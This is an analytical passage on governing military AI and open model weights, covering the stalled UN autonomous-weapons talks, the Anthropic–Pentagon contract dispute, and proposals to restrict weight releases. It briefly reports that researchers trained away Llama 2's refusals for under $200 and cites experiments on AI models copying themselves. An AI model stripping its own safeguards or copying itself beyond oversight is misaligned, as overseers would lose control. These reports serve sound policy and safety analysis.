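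In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a binding treaty by 2026. They wanted it to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict, such as weapons controlled by machine learning. They renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026 and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". Neither appeal asked for a ban on all autonomous weapons, which would have included the guns that protect ships.

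Many countries support rules. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports one large majority in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text. In practice the likely objectors were well known, but even if each of 120 countries were 99 per cent likely to accept a draft, and each decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 30 per cent (0.99¹²⁰).

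The expert group agreed on a report in early September 2026, after the United States and Russia had heavily weakened it, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The members then met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen countries wanted to finish it within a year. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the proposal changed by the early hours of Saturday 21 November:

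- Supporters began with a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol.
- On Friday this became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone at the conference seemed to understand.
- It then became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about two in the morning, the draft told members to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
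- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Guterres had asked the delegates for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message that same week. The members kept 2028 as their target date, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but they have not settled whether the result will be binding. The treaty that Guterres and Spoljaric wanted will not be ready by their 2026 deadline.

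Accounts differ on who was responsible. The summary of one version of the Associated Press story mentions only Russia's opposition, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames the United States. In Løvold's account, both countries weakened the text during the week, and Russia made the last objections. Its chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

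Russia and the United States have argued for years that the existing laws of war are enough. Those laws already forbid attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. American officials add that new rules could block weapons that would make war less deadly for civilians. India and Israel have also resisted a treaty. China has supported a ban since 2018, but it defines an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that, among other things, nobody can stop once it has started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban using this definition would forbid very little.

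Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also begin without them, although it might still stigmatize the weapons.

### Google and OpenAI

Google's limit came from a dispute with its staff. The company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the work and promise never to "build warfare technology", as Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* recounts. Google decided not to renew the contract. That June it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, but said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas.

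In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI uses it would not pursue. Its executives cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Google eroded its earlier commitment by replacing a fairly sharp line with a standard, and it did not answer the employees' objection that the company should stay out of warfare.

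In January 2024, OpenAI deleted its policy's ban on using its models for "military and warfare" but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. The company was open about wanting to allow national security work such as cybersecurity, but military AI had not become safer. The old rule was easier to apply, because an outsider can tell whether a customer is an army more easily than whether a task helps to develop a weapon.

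### Anthropic's two limits

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let these agencies use Claude in ways it forbids to other customers, such as for offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

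The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model, so it had to trust the department to comply. Bright lines are usually useful because compliance is easy to check, and these limits lacked that advantage.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

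The dispute then escalated quickly.

- **24 February 2026.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use an emergency law to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.
- **26 February.** Amodei refused, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
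- **27 February.** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.
- **3 March.** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The next day one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and the wider bans. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the law behind the designation was about sabotage by an adversary. Lin also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

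On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The majority held that this second law does not require a bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered deceptive acts rather than a supplier's open refusal. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing and becoming a national security threat.

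On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to. The Pentagon has stopped using Claude, somewhat later than planned, and has expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report based on one by the BBC, notes that Claude had been part of the Maven Smart System, a data platform that grew out of the project Google's employees opposed.

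The government's best argument is that elected leaders should decide how weapons are used, because voters can remove a president who misuses them but not a company's chief executive. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* to a supplier of critical technology that "reserves control over lawful military uses". Commanders do need to know that their tools will work. But Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. That answers much of the objection, because the department could have obtained unrestricted AI elsewhere without punishing Anthropic.

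"All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. No American statute or treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the department can rewrite. Unless Congress or a treaty restricts these weapons, a contract that allows "all lawful uses" permits whatever the department's policy permits.

### Sparing civilians, dignity and responsibility

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could make war less cruel, because a machine has no fear or anger and does not need to shoot first to protect itself. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. If machines made fewer mistakes than frightened young soldiers, more civilians would die under a ban.

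This is a serious argument, but it depends on how armies would use the weapons. Suppose a more precise weapon cuts civilian deaths per strike from two to one. An army that would have made 100 strikes with the old weapon, killing 200 civilians, might make 300 with the new one because it is cheaper and safer for its own soldiers. It would then kill 300 civilians. Guterres and Spoljaric similarly warned in 2023 that a sense of lower risk could make governments more willing to fight. A machine that is accurate in tests may also become less accurate when an enemy is trying to fool it.

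Some people object that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, wrote in 2013 that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, someone should at least consider a person's life before ending it. Critics reply that an artillery crew firing at a map reference does not consider anyone individually either. That reply weakens the objection, though it may also count against that use of artillery.

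The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon kills civilians in a way nobody intended or could have foreseen, it may be unfair to blame either the programmer or the commander, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Holding the commander legally responsible for switching on a weapon whose behaviour was hard to predict can partly solve this. Rapid approval creates almost the opposite problem, because the operator can always be blamed, even if they had no real chance of catching the error.

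Better machines could therefore resolve the worry about reliability, which was Anthropic's stated reason for its limit on weapons. Loosening that limit would then be a revision. Better machines would not resolve Heyns's objection, which is that even a perfectly accurate machine should not decide to kill.

### Whether these lines won permission

The claim that bright lines win public permission fits autonomous weapons poorly. A treaty was never a strong threat to the countries developing these weapons, because they could veto it in the forum where the talks took place. They also did not offer a bright line in exchange for avoiding regulation. Directive 3000.09 may have made American assurances more believable, but it is a standard rather than a bright line, and it is hard to show that any government dropped its demand for a treaty because of it. Governments have not adopted an international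 line that could later erode, although negotiators weakened the one that was proposed.

Google's pledge comes closer. Its employees threatened the company's reputation and its ability to recruit, and the pledge helped calm them, but no legislature was about to stop Google's work. Google weakened the pledge once competition increased, so it meets the fourth premise without clearly meeting the first or third. OpenAI also loosened its ban on military use without answering the worry behind it, and there is even less sign that the ban had held off any restriction.

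Anthropic's case reverses the claim, since the company lost the government's permission by keeping a line. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. In the same month that it refused Hegseth, it dropped its unilateral promise to pause, citing its competitors. Competitors were also ready to replace it at the Pentagon. Anthropic may have treated the two limits differently partly because a supplier can always refuse to sell a product for a task it thinks the product cannot do safely, whatever its rivals do. The refusal may have done little to limit what the American military can do with AI.

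## Whether to draw a line at releasing AI model weights

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could at least stop supplying Claude. A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer withhold the model from armies or anyone else.

A model's weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's help, and can train it further to change how it behaves. A model has open weights if the developer lets anyone download them.

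Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can delete them from its website but not from other people's computers. Even a release limited to certain users can become public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. NIH could have raised a containment level again if it had relaxed it too far, but a government that regrets letting a company publish a model can only block later releases.

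### Where a rule would have to cut

People often call open-weight models "open source", but the terms mean different things. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) explains that a developer of an open-weight model does not have to publish its training data, full code or training process. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, also wants the training code and detailed information about the data. Some open-weight licences also carry conditions, such as Meta's Llama licence, which required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

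Customers can also pay to customise a model without ever receiving its weights.

| What the developer offers | Where the weights are | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access to answers | On computers the developer controls | Yes |
| Paid access with further training on the customer's data | On computers the developer controls | Yes |
| Weights for selected researchers | On the researchers' computers | Only if nobody leaks them |
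| Open weights | Anywhere | No |
| Open weights with training code and data | Anywhere | No |

A rule against irreversible releases would have to apply to models whose weights can be downloaded. A ban on "customisable" models would also cover services that a developer can switch off in a minute. If the rule banned "open-source" models instead, a company could still publish its weights under a licence forbidding some commercial uses, and the file would be just as easy to download.

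The rule "nobody may publish the weights of a dangerous model" is clear about which act it bans, since publishing a file is easy to observe, but much less clear about which models are dangerous.

### Companies that changed course

OpenAI was the first prominent company to hold back a language model as a precaution. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model for fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own replica. OpenAI had arguably made a small revision to its line, based on some evidence gained by waiting, but the replica also left little reason to keep waiting.

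OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, without publishing the weights, and kept its main models closed from then on. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong reasoning model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness. That August, OpenAI published two open-weight models. It had first trained a version of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that even this version did not reach its "High" capability threshold. Training a dangerous version is a much better test than watching for misuse, because it tries in advance what a hostile user would do with the weights.

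Meta became the best-known American advocate of open weights when it made Llama 2 free to most companies in July 2023. Two years later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta still releases open-weight models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) lists its Muse Glimmer among current American ones.

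Chinese developers have mostly moved towards publishing their models' weights. Baidu's chief executive defended closed models in 2024, but the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in 2025. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models but kept some of the largest closed. According to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, including Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

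Competition seems to explain these changes better than evidence about danger does. A company that is behind has less to sell than the leader and can win users by giving its model away. OpenAI tested its models before publishing them, but it reconsidered its policy when DeepSeek became a serious rival.

### What Washington and Beijing have decided

In July 2024 the US Commerce Department published a report on open weights that President Biden had requested. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. It also recommended that officials consider marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds beyond that already posed by closed models and other tools.

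President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but on 2 June 2026 he signed his own, which set up voluntary government access to some advanced models before release. Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* describes the order as a departure for an administration that had resisted such measures. The framework that followed in August covers only closed models, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it does not restrict open models after release. The framework therefore leaves out open models, even though they cannot be withdrawn after release as closed models can.

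Officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open weights, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). The government had still not published the framework in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

American officials have worried more about who makes open models than about their openness. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes officials considering procurement rules and security warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. By 20 November they were discussing a rule that would require companies to disclose such use, but AsiaOne reports that they had not restricted the Chinese developers.

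One bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three others that would let the government block dangerous models. One of these, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. Officials could use this power to prevent an irreversible release if they acted before publication, but it might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech.

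China has not settled its policy either. In July Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness", then called for ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government wants both and has yet to decide how to balance them, though some observers took the first remark as a commitment to open releases.

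### Europe's exemption and its countable limit

The EU's AI Act gives open-source models lighter treatment up to a limit. Their developers do not have to maintain technical documentation, supply information to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains that they must still obey copyright law and summarise their training data. They also lose the exemption if they make money from the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

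The exemption also ends if a model poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure, whether its weights are open or closed. These rules do not forbid publishing weights. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but such an order would not erase copies that people had already downloaded.

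The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train a model. Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

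Like the fourteen-day rule, a limit on computing can be checked by counting. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls computing a pragmatic but indirect proxy for risk, and favours it partly because it lets regulators act early. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing rules rely on figures companies report themselves, so regulators have to trust the developers' counts.

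The limit is also flexible for models below it, since the Commission may decide that a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations still poses systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could do so for ESM3, a biological model trained with about 10²⁴ operations.

The bigger problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a given level of language performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold each year. At that rate, a developer two years from now could match a model at today's threshold with 10²⁵ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and the presumption would not apply to the new model. A dangerous ability that first took 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall below the threshold in about a year and a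 half.

The computing a model uses after training matters too, because a model often does better when it has longer to work on a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the EU limit doesn't count this computing, and neither did the American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Trump revoked.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member governments can veto. The Act contains no formula for automatic adjustment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that experts and governments wanted an update because tens of models would soon pass the existing threshold. The Commission had made a review one of its priorities for the year but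 had not committed to a change.

Whether the limit should go up or down depends on what it is meant to guard against. The Act defines the abilities it covers by comparison with the most advanced models, so the limit has to rise as developers train larger ones. But someone who fears that a model could help a terrorist make a virus cares about a fixed level of ability, and more efficient training is then a reason to lower the limit. Raising it to 10²⁶ would be revision under the purpose written into the law, but that person would see it as erosion unless tests had shown that models between the old and new limits were safe.

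### Removable safeguards and a short head start

The first argument for restricting the release of weights is that it lets users avoid safeguards. A company that sells access can block dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Someone who has the weights can run the model without these controls and train away its tendency to refuse. In 2023 researchers trained away that tendency in a version of Llama 2 for less than $200, and Hedlin writes that users can still often remove safeguards easily.

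Developers may be able to make this harder. In 2025 researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed texts on dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model resisted extensive later attempts to teach it the subject, but it could still use such information when someone included it with a question. For now, testers should assume that hostile users will be able to use any capability an open model has.

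Open models are also not far behind closed ones. CFG's *Beyond the binary* cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that they trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Hedlin reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber abilities at four to seven months. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical in cybersecurity. If the gap stays the same, a model with similar cyber abilities but without Astra's safeguards will become available to download between January and April 2027.

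That gap gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before every attacker has the same tools. A rule that lengthened the gap could be useful even if open models still caught up.

### The case for openness

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, makes the fullest argument for open weights. Companies can adapt an open model to their own needs, keep their data on their own computers and avoid depending on one supplier. The letter warns that a few closed models would leave critical technology in few hands and create single points of failure. It also argues that outside researchers can examine open models and find weaknesses that the developer of a closed model might miss.

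Good evidence supports much of this. AsiaOne reports that Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen, and that Thomson Reuters retrained a Qwen model to its own standards and runs it entirely on its own systems. The three most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in October were Chinese. Researchers benefit too, since the Fudan, Palisade and Anthropic experiments on self-copying all used models anyone can download.

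The letter concedes that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Dario Amodei doubts that this argument holds everywhere. He fears that a capable model could quickly help someone weaponise a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years to deliver. The disagreement probably depends mainly on how quickly defenders can respond. A software company can send out a fix within days of learning about a flaw, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast. Openness is therefore easier to defend for cyber abilities than for biological ones, and a single rule for "open weights" ignores this difference.

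Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, rather than a ban. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He adds that the tests would have to be global, which means China would have to agree.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips needed to run open models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes the complaint that extra scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. The article came out on 22 July. By the following weekend, OpenAI and Google had signed Nvidia's letter, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called Anthropic the only leading laboratory that had declined. OpenAI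 could support more testing and oppose a ban without contradicting itself, but the speed of the signings suggests that few companies wanted to appear opposed to open models.

### Drawing a line after the practice has spread

It is too late to forbid open weights in general, since people already have capable models and will keep them, but governments may still be able to forbid releasing the weights of the next, more dangerous models. Similarly, governments banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, long after armies had laid millions, because they could still prevent new ones.

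But there is no obvious place to draw a line this late. In 2019, "publish nothing" would have been a clear focal point. A regulator drawing a line now would have no good answer to Schelling's question, "If not here, where?", because they would have to explain why Kimi K3 is acceptable and a slightly better model is not.

Judging each release by its marginal risk makes this worse. Suppose the rule allows any model that is at most 10 per cent more dangerous than the most dangerous one already public. If each release goes up to the limit, eight releases will more than double the danger allowed (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), without anyone breaking the rule or voting to change it. Each decision is sound, because banning a model adds little safety when people can already download a similar one for free. A fixed limit avoids this drift, but it has to be set above the risk of models already public, and it loses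 much of its value once any developer publishes a model that exceeds it.

Requiring developers to complete specified tests before publishing weights looks more promising. An inspector could check whether the tests were done, and few companies can train the largest models. Deciding what counts as a pass would still take judgement. The rule would also have to bind Chinese developers, who publish most of the strongest open models and whose government is undecided.

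### Permission without a line

Developers have mostly not won permission to release model weights by accepting a bright line. OpenAI faced no serious threat of restriction when it held back GPT-2, and it offered to delay the release rather than limit it. The Commerce Department decided against restrictions in 2024 because it lacked evidence for them, and it asked developers for no commitments in return.

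The threat was more real in July 2026, when American officials were weighing measures against Chinese models. The industry responded with a letter asking for no "premature restrictions". PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counts 77 signatories. They appealed to the benefits of openness and the fear of losing to China, and named no model too dangerous to publish. By then many American companies also depended on open models, so a ban would have hurt the people officials wanted to protect.

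The European exemption comes closest to supporting the claim that bright lines win public permission for risky technologies. Legislators exempted open-source developers from some duties and set a numerical limit on the exemption. But the exemption reduced paperwork rather than lifting a ban, and there is little evidence that the limit persuaded anyone to grant it.
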